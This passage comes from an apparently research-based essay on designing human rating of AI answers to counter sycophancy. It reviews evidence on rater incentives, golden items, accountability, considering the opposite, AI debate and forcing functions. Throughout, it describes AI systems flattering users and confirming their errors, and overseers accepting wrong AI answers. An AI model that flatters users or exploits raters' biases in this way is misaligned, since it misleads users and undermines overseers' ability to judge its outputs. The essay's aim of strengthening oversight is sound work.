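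Coyne argues that whether this is a problem depends on why a company asks for ratings at all, and describes three possible roles for raters:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time to consider. The designers can overrule a rater whenever they disagree.
- **Evidence.** Raters tell the designers something they did not know, either about the world or about what a community thinks. The designers have reason to listen even when they disagree.
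- **Authority.** Raters decide, as a randomly chosen or representative group, in the way that a small legislature would. Their decision counts because of whom they represent, whether or not it is correct.

Scored examples written by the company suit the first role but undermine the third, because representatives who must reproduce the company's answers can't represent anyone else's views. If the company wants evidence about a community's views, it should not remove raters for disagreeing with the company or with one another, since their disagreement is part of what it wants to measure.

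Coyne recommends dividing a rating into parts and choosing a role for each. A judgment about flattery divides fairly naturally:

| Question for the rater | Role that fits | What the guidelines should do |
|---|---|---|
| Is the user's claim true? | Evidence about facts | Say that correctness matters most, and use raters who can check |
| Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Mostly extension | Show the company's preferred style in scored examples |
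| Would people find the reply offensive? | Evidence about a community | Ask a representative group and keep a record of disagreement |
| Should the assistant take a side on a controversial political question? | Authority | Let a representative group decide |

On this view, the objection is weak against the correctness score in the candle example, because the rule requires raters to check whether 250 is the right figure, and the company's opinion cannot change the answer. It is stronger against the tone score, but Coyne thinks companies have a legitimate interest in the tone of their products. It is strongest on political questions, where a company could use a rule against "excessive agreement" to train a model to argue with opinions its staff dislike.

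Without guidelines, raters still have to apply some standard, so their ratings would not be neutral. If they are told only to judge whether answers are helpful, truthful and harmless, one rater may guess what the company wants, another may think of public opinion, and a third may follow personal taste. Coyne calls this "fragmentation" and suggests it may partly explain why raters often disagree. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Buyl and colleagues, which found that annotators have a lot of discretion in interpreting such principles and that their judgments often vary.

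A company can also misdescribe what it has done by teaching raters its own rules and then announcing that people preferred the resulting model. This makes the raters seem partly responsible for the model's behaviour, although they had little say in it. Coyne compares this to laundering. The company can avoid it by publishing the guidelines along with the ratings.

Someone also has to decide how much each part counts. In the candle example, correctness gets 4 points and tone gets 1, but facts about candles can't settle that choice, and Coyne's framework leaves open who should make it. Raters can at least record the two scores separately, so the company can change the weights later without collecting new ratings. Separate scores would also show whether a warning or a course had made raters better at spotting mistakes or had only led them to give lower scores for warmth.

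Training can lead raters to follow a rule they don't fully agree with. After the delivery experiment, people who had learned the points rule were asked how often they agreed with it, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Their average answer was 4.2, yet they had followed the rule in about three quarters of their choices. A company that wants to know what its raters think should therefore ask them before training them.

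## Paying for accuracy and making raters explain themselves

Raters who have learned a standard may still not apply it. If a company pays them by the item, every minute they spend checking an answer lowers their hourly earnings. Paying for accuracy or making raters explain their choices gives them a reason to try harder. A rater who skimmed the candle seller's message and missed the arithmetic mistake could then find it on a second reading, but extra effort may not help a rater who read both answers carefully and sincerely thinks the flattering one is better, because that rater doesn't know there is a mistake to find.

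In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) represent a rater's commitment as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (full). It multiplies the score difference in the choice model, as Horter and colleagues' reliability multiplier does. This version of the model contains no bias, but adding one shows how extra effort can fail. In the business-plan example, a biased rater sees the flattering answer as better by 0.3. This rater chooses it 54% of the time at a commitment of 0.5 and 57% of the time at full commitment. Effort helps only if it changes how good the answers seem, for instance because the rater checks how serious the plan's flaw is.

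### When money improves judgment

In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people earned for performing well. The most common result was no change in average performance. Money helped mainly on tasks where people could do better just by concentrating or persisting. In one study, people tried to remember 28 controls that an auditor might look for in a firm. Those paid for correct answers worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 controls, compared with 9.8 for those on a flat fee. When they only had to recognise the controls on a new list, being paid for correct answers made almost no difference (16.3 against 15.8).

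Payment did harm in a few studies. In one, people used students' grades to predict which students had won honours. The researchers gave some of them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid people got 66% right, while paid people tended to abandon the formula and got 63%. A bonus could similarly lead raters to override a sound scoring rule with their own impressions.

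Camerer and Hogarth explain the mixed results by "cognitive capital", the skills, rules and strategies that people bring to a task. Extra effort helps only people who have the right ones. They also cite a meta-analysis by Jenkins and colleagues, in which most of the 41 studies that measured the quantity of work found that pay increased it. Only six studies measured quality, and they found weak effects.

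### A month's income for a right answer

Perhaps the bonuses in those studies were too small. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. In the main comparison, a correct answer earned either $1.30 or $130. The larger sum was more than the median student's monthly income.

With the large bonus, students spent 39% longer on the questions overall. The table shows how much the bonus helped on five of the six tasks. The last column gives the largest improvement within the 95% confidence interval.

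| Task | Extra time | Correct with small bonus | Change with large bonus (points) | Largest plausible gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 35% | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Medical and accident risks, given as probabilities | 47% | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| The same kind of risks, given as counts with a diagram | 52% | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Testing a rule about abstract cards | 30% | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
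| Testing a rule about drinking ages | 28% | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

Only the improvement on the puzzles was statistically significant. In a typical puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10, but anyone who checks the sum can see that this is wrong. The probability questions are harder to correct by checking, because extra time may not help a person who doesn't know how to combine the figures.

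The sixth task measured anchoring. Students generated an arbitrary number from their phone number and year of birth, then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Each extra point on the arbitrary number raised their estimates by about half a point, whichever bonus they could earn. However, Camerer and Hogarth found studies in which payment reduced anchoring, so the evidence on this bias is mixed.

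The candle seller's mistake resembles the one in the bat-and-ball problem, since a rater who redoes the sum will find it. Praise that makes a weak answer seem better is closer to anchoring, because the rater has nothing to recalculate. Enke and colleagues did not test flattery, but their results give little reason to expect that a bonus would remove its effect. Experts would probably be more hopeful, since the 68 researchers and students who forecast the results expected the large bonus to improve performance by about 25% on average.

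Bonuses also haven't stopped people who check AI outputs from accepting mistakes. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct judgments, and the evaluators still approved many wrong answers, though the study had no unpaid group for comparison. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, announcing a bonus had no detectable effect.

### Paying people not to lean on AI

An overseer can accept an AI system's answer in seconds, while working out the answer takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that accepting too many answers can therefore be a rational response to ordinary pay. In their model, a person accepts the AI system's answer when

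A ≥ H − c / (r + p)

Here A is the system's chance of being right, H is the person's own chance, c is the cost of the person's effort, r is the reward for a correct answer and p is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty, and the person would give up a penny to avoid the effort. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should accept answers from a system that is right only 64% of the time. Warning the person about the system's errors would not change this, because they already know the error rate.

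The proposed remedy is a bonus for people who solve the problem themselves and get it right. In the model, a bonus of c/H exactly cancels the cost of effort, which in this example is 1.25 pence.

Holstein and colleagues tested two bonus schemes on 180 people recruited online, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with suggestions from an AI system. The first group earned 6 pence per correct answer. The second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence for each image they chose to solve themselves and got right. The third also earned 3 pence per correct answer, but could earn a targeted bonus of 6 pence only on images where the system's confidence was low. Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80.

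| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the system's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the system | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the suggestion, but overall accuracy changed by only about one point. Some people collected the bonus without thinking harder by choosing to solve the image and then submitting the answer they had just seen. One participant admitted doing this even when the system's recommendation was correct.

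The targeted bonus looks better, especially on images where people usually do better than the system. Holstein and colleagues report the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but none is larger than about 0.26 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a simple comparison would need a difference of about 0.36 to reach significance, so the gains could be due to chance. The fall in acceptance is much clearer, at more than 1.3 standard deviations.

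A company that paid raters for rejecting flattering answers would probably also get more rejections without better judgment.

### Paying raters to agree with one another

Most requests for advice have no answer key, so a company might instead pay raters for matching one another. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering wrong answer and 40% prefer the correct one, and each rater earns 10 pence for making the same choice as another rater picked at random. Choosing the flattering answer earns an average of 6 pence, while choosing the correct one earns 4. A rater who spots the mistake therefore loses a third of the expected bonus by choosing the correct answer.

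The pressure to switch grows as more raters do so. If a quarter of the raters who prefer the correct answer switch, the flattering one wins 70% of choices and the remaining honest raters' average bonus falls to 3 pence. When the split reaches 90 to 10, agreement looks excellent, and the flattering answer's lead on the choice model's scale has grown from 0.4 to 2.2, although nobody's opinion of either answer has changed.

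A warning could make this worse. If raters are paid for matching the majority, telling them that most people prefer flattering answers gives them a reason to choose those answers.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that raters paid for agreeing with each other do best by ranking answers honestly if each of their honest comparisons is more likely than not to match another rater's. This must hold whatever else the rater has noticed about the answers. It does hold in standard models where each rater sees the true quality plus some random error of their own. The condition can fail when raters share a taste for flattery, because a rater who sees a mistake in a flattering answer may also realise that most others will miss it.

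The form of the bonus also matters, because companies often pay a lump sum to raters who score above some cut-off, and a scheme that makes honesty best on average may not make it the best way to pass the cut-off. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that no existing scheme for scoring raters against their peers avoids this problem without strong assumptions. They propose one that avoids it when raters have only two judgments to choose from. But even a perfect scheme only encourages raters to say what they think, so those who sincerely prefer the flattering answer will still choose it.

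### Paying for correct answers on hidden items

It is safer to hide items with known answers among the ordinary ones and pay raters according to how well they do on the hidden items. Liu and colleagues analyse a simple contract that pays raters a base amount, plus a bonus if their answers to the hidden items pass a test. They conclude that the right answer to each hidden item should be nearly certain and that the item should look like all the others. In their experiments, such items revealed more about how people were working than the usual attention checks, which tell people to give a particular response.

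Paying raters for accuracy differs from screening them by agreement only if somebody has established the correct answers independently. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to help select their items. If a company did the same with a reward model that favours flattery, it could end up paying its raters to favour flattery too.

The mix of items matters as much as the answers. As in a training course, when one answer is flattering and the other is plain, the flattering one should be correct half the time. If it is wrong in 16 pairs out of 20, a rater who always rejects it gets 80% right without checking whether either answer is correct.

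Warmth and agreement also need to vary separately, and the candle message shows how. The user can say 250, which is wrong, or 600, which is right. In either case, the compliment can go in the correct answer or the wrong one. This gives four items:

| User's figure | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Warm, disagrees | Plain, agrees |
| 250 | Plain, disagrees | Warm, agrees |
| 600 | Warm, agrees | Plain, disagrees |
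| 600 | Plain, agrees | Warm, disagrees |

A rater who always rejects the warm answer will be right on two of the four versions, and so will a rater who always rejects the answer that agrees. Each rater should see only one version, since repetition would reveal that it is a test. The hidden set should also include pairs in which both answers are plain or both are warm, because otherwise raters may recognise a test by the contrast in tone.

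Near-certain answers are often easy to find, so hidden items that rely on them mostly test whether raters are paying attention. A rater can pass all of these items and still believe a persuasive misconception like those Sharma and colleagues gave their crowdworkers.

### Explaining a choice to someone

Raters may also think harder if they expect to justify their choices. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when this expectation reduces biases, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. The expectation helps when people learn, before forming a view, that they will have to explain how they reached it to an audience whose opinions they don't know. They then try to anticipate objections. If they know what the audience thinks, the easiest course is to agree. People who have already committed to a view tend to defend it.

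These conditions are hard to meet. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that people also need to respect the audience. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability sometimes encouraged them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) cites research linking accountability to flawed performance evaluations, and evaluating performance is similar to a rater's work.

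Research on automated aids is closer to an overseer's work. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which students did simulated flight tasks, some of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right, yet on the six occasions when its instruction contradicted the other instruments, they followed it 3.92 times on average. They did so even though they underestimated its accuracy, thinking its instructions were correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

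In a further experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer errors with the aid. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried accountability with professional pilots and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors. Accountability may work only when people take it seriously, or careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

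A rating programme could tell raters at the start of a shift that a reviewer will ask them what they checked for a random sample of their choices. Raters should write their reasons before choosing, since reasons written afterwards are likely to become a defence of the choice. They also need to know the standard without knowing which answer the reviewer prefers. If they think the reviewer is looking for sycophancy, they will see the blunter answer as the safe choice and write whatever explanation supports it.

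Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, point out that a manager has to settle many details of an accountability system, including the reviewer's status and whether the reviewer examines the process or the result. Most combinations of these details remain untested on people who rate AI answers.

### When correct answers are scarce

Paying raters by the item makes accuracy expensive. Suppose raters earn 50 pence per pair and spend two minutes on each, which comes to £15 an hour. Checking a claim properly takes another four minutes, so it costs them £1 in lost earnings. If one pair in 20 is a hidden item, and checking raises a rater's chance of judging it correctly from 60% to 90%, the bonus for each correct hidden item would have to be about £67 to make checking every pair worthwhile. That would cost the company about £3 per pair, whereas paying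 raters directly for the extra four minutes would cost £1.

For difficult pairs, the company would do better to pay raters for their time and use a few hidden items to check that they are using it. The company could threaten dismissal instead of paying the £67 bonus, but raters who fear losing their jobs have more reason to guess what the company wants.

The company can also determine correct answers after the ratings are in. It could pick one pair in 50 at random, have an expert spend 20 minutes on it, and pay a bonus to raters who chose the better answer. If the expert earns £60 an hour, the expert's time adds 40 pence per pair, or less per rating if several raters judged the same pairs. Unlike hidden items chosen because their answers are certain, the sample would include hard cases from ordinary work. The expert must judge each pair without seeing the raters' choices, and the company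 should leave out pairs that even the expert cannot settle, because a bonus on those would reward raters for predicting the expert's taste.

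## Changing what raters see and the steps they follow

A company that pays raters for extra time can have them argue against their first impression, show them both sides of a question, or have them answer before they see the AI system's answer. Raters can follow any of these steps without believing that they are biased, which avoids the problem that the bias blind spot creates for warnings. Several of the steps have helped people catch an AI system's mistakes, but they have rarely raised overall accuracy when the system was usually right.

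### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible with getting them to consider the opposite of what they believed. They prompted the latter either with a direct instruction or with materials that made the opposite easier to imagine. They ran two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

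Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, describe one form of the step, in which people judging a scientific study asked themselves whether they would have rated its quality the same if it had reached the opposite conclusion. Someone who already feels fair will see nothing to change when told to be fair, but they can still answer this question. If they realise they would have complained about the small sample, they have found a specific flaw they had overlooked.

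Listing counterarguments also spares people from guessing how large their bias is. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer explained anchoring by saying that an anchor makes people think of facts that fit it. They asked experts in a real-world setting to list arguments against an anchor, and this reduced its effect. The experts were adding considerations that the anchor had led them to overlook, so they did not have to work out how much to adjust their estimates. A rater swayed by a flattering answer could likewise list what the other answer does better.

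Other explanations are less encouraging. Axt and To note that people who consider the opposite may settle halfway between two views, or feel less certain and move towards the middle. Moving towards the middle corrects overconfidence, but it does not change which answer a rater prefers. In the business-plan example, a biased rater sees the flattering answer as better by 0.3 and chooses it 57% of the time. Halving that lead to 0.15 lowers the share to 54%, so the rater still chooses the worse answer more often. The rater will prefer the better answer only after finding a reason that outweighs the praise.

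The opposite that raters consider also has to be believable. In an experiment that Axt and To describe, people explained why a taste for risk might make someone a worse firefighter, and some then explained why it might make no difference. Considering the second possibility made them read the evidence more accurately, but a follow-up suggested that this works only when the alternative seems plausible. A rater who has to defend an obviously bad answer will probably learn nothing from doing so.

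Researchers have tested considering the opposite on many kinds of judgment. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, people who learned to think in opposites were more likely to discover a hidden rule. But the effects are sometimes small and uneven. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high anchor rated a supplier's costs at 5.75 on average if they considered the opposite and 6.21 if they did not. Their service ratings did not clearly differ. A lower rating is also not necessarily more accurate.

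### Showing arguments for both answers

An AI system can write the opposing case so that raters do not have to think of it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in the first of two studies in *Confirmation bias*. They told everyone that the system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which is roughly what most overseers know about the systems they check.

The 192 participants each answered four questions, each with two possible answers. The subjects were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Recchia and colleagues had tested a 2023 OpenAI model on the questions beforehand and chosen them so that it was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants gave a first answer and said how confident they were. Half of them then read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Everyone could question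 the model before answering again. Participants typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model. Those who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on how much people improved.

The arguments did seem to help on the questions the model had got wrong. People who had read them were right more often on those questions, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss where the model was right. This comparison was exploratory (they had not planned it before seeing the data), so it needs repeating. But people who read the arguments also moved less towards the model's answers in general, and their stated probabilities were less accurate because they were less confident in a model that was usually right.

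Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) ended up with the right answer. The overall figures imply that participants were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Catching contradictions will be harder with a model whose mistakes are consistent.

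An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 was more hopeful. People who talked to a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the experiment, they found that on factual questions people did worse if the conversation went beyond one exchange. Participants may have done well simply by using their own knowledge when they had it and copying the chatbot when they did not. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

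Half of the participants in the 2025 study also heard about a £6 bonus. They would earn it if an AI system imitating their way of questioning the model improved its accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on 72 other questions. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy. Nobody earned it, although one participant's method came close at 84.9%. Because the bonus did not depend directly on participants' own answers, this is weak evidence about paying raters for accuracy.

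### Twenty minutes of research

The people in that study had little time and could not look anything up. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written, which they could research to check its answer.

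This guidance did not help. People with it got 73% right, compared with 74% for people without it, and neither group did better than GPT-4 alone. In a planned secondary analysis, the group with guidance moved slightly less towards the correct answers. The guidance itself may have been part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction.

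Recchia and colleagues ran the study in two waves. All the freelancers earned $17.50 per question, and the 39 people in the second wave could also earn $15 for each correct answer.

| | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, no accuracy bonus | 72% | 74% |
| Second wave, $15 per correct answer | 75% | 74% |

The guidance group did significantly worse in the first wave but not in the second. Analyzing the waves separately was exploratory, and the researchers changed both the instructions and the pay between waves, so the table cannot isolate the bonus's effect. Still, it shows no sign of a large effect, even though the bonus was nearly as big as the basic fee.

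Another, more worrying exploratory result was that people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong and even when they could earn the bonus. Recchia and colleagues think people became more confident in the whole answer when they found any fact that supported part of it. For example, a rater who checks the candle seller's figure will find that the division is correct, but may not notice that the figure leaves out the cost of making the candles.

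Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, this could easily be chance, but it is still a reason to test whether skilled raters should do their research before they read the answer.

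### Two AI systems arguing

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 to supervise systems with more knowledge than their judges. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than continuing to defend one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early tests of debate, which had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that when only the debaters could read the text, people judged better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Khan and colleagues found the same advantage with stronger AI debaters in 2024. But when Kenton and colleagues used AI judges that year, the judges did not consistently answer better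 after a debate than on their own unless the debaters had information that the judges lacked.

Newer experiments use topics on which people already hold beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question both. In others, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random, so it was right about half the time. Each session took about 11 minutes.

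| Judges | Debate, before and after | Single adviser, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from the single adviser. Most of this advantage came from judges with mainstream views, whom the single adviser often misled. For sceptical judges, the advantage was about 5 points and not statistically significant.

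The benefit of replacing a single adviser with a debate depends on how often the adviser is right. Rahman and colleagues report that judges were correct 84% of the time when the single adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If an adviser is right with probability p, its judges should be correct 84p + 37(1 − p) percent of the time. When p is about 0.7, this equals the 70% accuracy that judges achieved after debates. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, judges would be correct 79% of the time with the adviser, compared with 70% after a debate. Judges who knew that the adviser was this reliable would probably follow it even more often.

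Recchia and colleagues make the related objection that a real AI system usually argues for the answer it has chosen as correct, not one a researcher has assigned. In 2025, they knew of no published test in which people judged better with any such method than with a modern model arguing for its own choice.

Debate looks more useful against sycophancy, because a sycophantic system argues for whatever the person already thinks, while a debate guarantees that the judge hears a case against their first view. When judges in Rahman and colleagues' study started with the wrong answer and a single adviser defended it, only 19% ended up correct. After debates, about 45% of judges who had started with the wrong answer corrected it, and about 85% of those who had started with the right one kept it.

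### What people learned from debates in 2026

In experiments published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested debate with a stronger model and less familiar subjects. The 507 human judges in total considered questions about ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. Each person judged only one question, so nobody could learn from earlier debates.

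Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Among people who questioned a single adviser, the change from 51.3% to 48.8% was not significant. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the debate group started unusually low and might have improved somewhat for that reason alone. The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the other. With groups that small, the 9-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance.

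The judges' combined votes were more accurate after a debate. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% with majority voting, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by the judges' confidence. This fits the earlier arithmetic of shared bias. A majority of three independent judges is right only 37% of the time if each judge is right 41.3% of the time, but 61% of the time if a debate raises each judge's accuracy to 57.6%. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

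People's confidence also helped predict whether their judgments were correct. Carro and colleagues found that 75% of judgments were correct when people rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100, but just over a quarter of judgments met that threshold. A rating programme could accept confident choices after a debate and send the rest to experts, but experts would then have to judge most cases.

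Companies that want to save money by having AI judges read the debates should first test whether debate makes those judges more accurate. In the same research, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

### Answering first, or waiting

Interface designers have tried simpler steps, called cognitive forcing functions, to stop people from accepting an AI system's suggestions automatically. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI system offered suggestions with explanations, and it was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

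Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after a forcing step, which was giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. Another group had no AI help. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient. The last row is calculated from the other two and is approximate.

| | No AI help | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
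| Meals the system got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the system got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing steps more than tripled accuracy on the meals that the system got wrong, but people with no AI help still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the system got only a quarter of the meals wrong. A 19-point gain on those meals adds about 5 points overall, and a 5-point loss on the rest cancels most of that. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait.

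Having raters answer before they see the model's answer is not enough by itself. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' two studies and in the debate experiments did this, and many still made mistakes by following the AI system.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) forced people to pause only when they seemed likely to rely too much on the AI system. Participants answered 30 questions each. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw the AI system's, decided whether to change theirs, and then learned which answer was right and rated their trust in the system out of 10. When trust was above 8, some participants had to wait 10 seconds before making a final decision, which reduced overreliance at those moments. A different delay, during which participants saw a message that the AI system was thinking, did not help those who trusted it too little.

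They also tried a form of considering the opposite, in which the system gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong when people's trust in it was high. This made people 8–20% more accurate in cases where they had first disagreed with the system. Both doctors making diagnoses and ordinary people answering science questions benefited. Giving such reasons every time was less useful, and in one version of the science task it left highly trusting people worse off than giving no reasons.

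Timing the steps this way may be difficult in a rating programme. The groups had only 20 or 30 people each, and participants learned the right answer after every question, which raters normally do not. The method also relied on people reporting their trust. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried instead to predict trust from how the sessions had gone, they were poor at identifying moments of very high or low trust.

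Forcing steps also failed in a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, cited in *AI Watchdog*, in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. The three steps tested did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had likewise found that people who enjoy such thinking benefited more from forcing steps.

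The experiment on just-in-time warnings in *AI Watchdog*, the only one of these tests to include sycophancy, gives little support to forcing. The warning alone cut the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. People flagged only 4% of the sycophantic replies as manipulative, a smaller share than for some more obvious tactics.

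### What each step costs

The table uses the earlier rate of £15 an hour, or 25 pence a minute. Times marked "about" are estimates, and the others come from the experiments.

| Step | Extra time and cost per item | When the AI system is right | Use against factual errors | Use against flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider the opposite | About 1 minute, 25p | May lower justified confidence | Good if the rater knows enough to find the flaw | Good, if the rater imagines the praise in the other answer |
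| Read arguments for both answers | About 2 minutes, 50p | No loss of accuracy found, but less confidence | Promising where the system is wrong | Helps if the argument names what the praise hides |
| Read a debate | About 3 minutes, 75p | Probably worse than one reliable adviser | Good for disputed claims | Ensures a case against the user's view |
| Question two debaters | 11 minutes, £2.75 | As above | As above | As above |
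| Answer first | About 1 minute, 25p | Slightly fewer right answers | Good if the rater can solve the problem | Good, because the rater has a view before reading the praise |
| Forced pause | 10–30 seconds, 4–13p | Slightly fewer right answers | Helps with mistakes that a second look reveals | Weak, because the praise is still there |
| Research with AI guidance | 20 minutes, £5 | Less trust in correct answers | No benefit found | Not suited |

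The entries on flattery are mostly inferences, since these experiments tested factual questions. The participants also checked a single suggestion, as an overseer does, whereas some raters compare two answers. If the two answers disagree, the rater is already reading something like a short debate. When both repeat the user's mistake, the rater's situation is more like having a single adviser who is wrong, and the rater has more need of an opposing argument.

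Explanations can make a step take less effort if they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* summarises research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested incomplete explanations, which were meant to make people think. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these than with no explanation, but complete explanations worked better.

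### One rating item, redesigned

Consider the candle seller again, who wrongly believes that 250 sales a month are enough to break even. Answer A compliments the user on planning ahead and confirms the figure. Answer B says plainly that the user needs to sell 600. In an ordinary rating task, the rater sees the message and both answers together and chooses the better one, which takes about two minutes. The redesigned item has five steps:

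1. **Solve the problem before seeing the user's answer.** The rater sees the prices and costs but not the figure of 250, and works out how many candles the user must sell.
2. **Read both answers and write down what each one claims.** The full message now appears, with the answers in random order. The rater records 250 for A and 600 for B.
3. **Make the best case for the figure they reject.** A rater who got 600 might write that 250 sales bring in £3,000, which matches the fixed costs. They can then see what this leaves out, which is the £1,750 it costs to make 250 candles.
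4. **Score correctness.** Under the scoring rule from the guidelines, B gets 4 points and A gets none.
5. **Imagine the praise in the other answer, then score tone.** The rater asks whether they would have given the same correctness scores if B had opened with the compliment. If not, they correct the scores before adding up to 1 point each for tone.

Step 3 matters most for a rater who made the same mistake as the user. Someone who wrote 250 in step 1 will feel confirmed when the friendly answer agrees, so answering first could strengthen their preference for the wrong answer. Arguing for 600 makes them ask how anyone could get that number, and the obvious place to look is the cost of making the candles. If they still can't see how, the programme could show them a short argument for each figure.

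The same steps should protect correct answers that agree with the user. If the user had calculated 600, the rater would reach the same figure, find that the argument for 250 fails, and give the warm answer full marks. The programme should include items like this when it tests the design.

When a user asks for comments on a business plan, the rater has no figure to calculate, but can still read the plan first, write down its most serious weakness, and then check whether each answer mentions it. This can widen the quality gap the rater sees between the answers, but it doesn't reduce the effect of the praise. If the gap in the plain answer's favor grew from 0.5 to 1, raters would choose the flattering answer 45% of the time instead of 57%.

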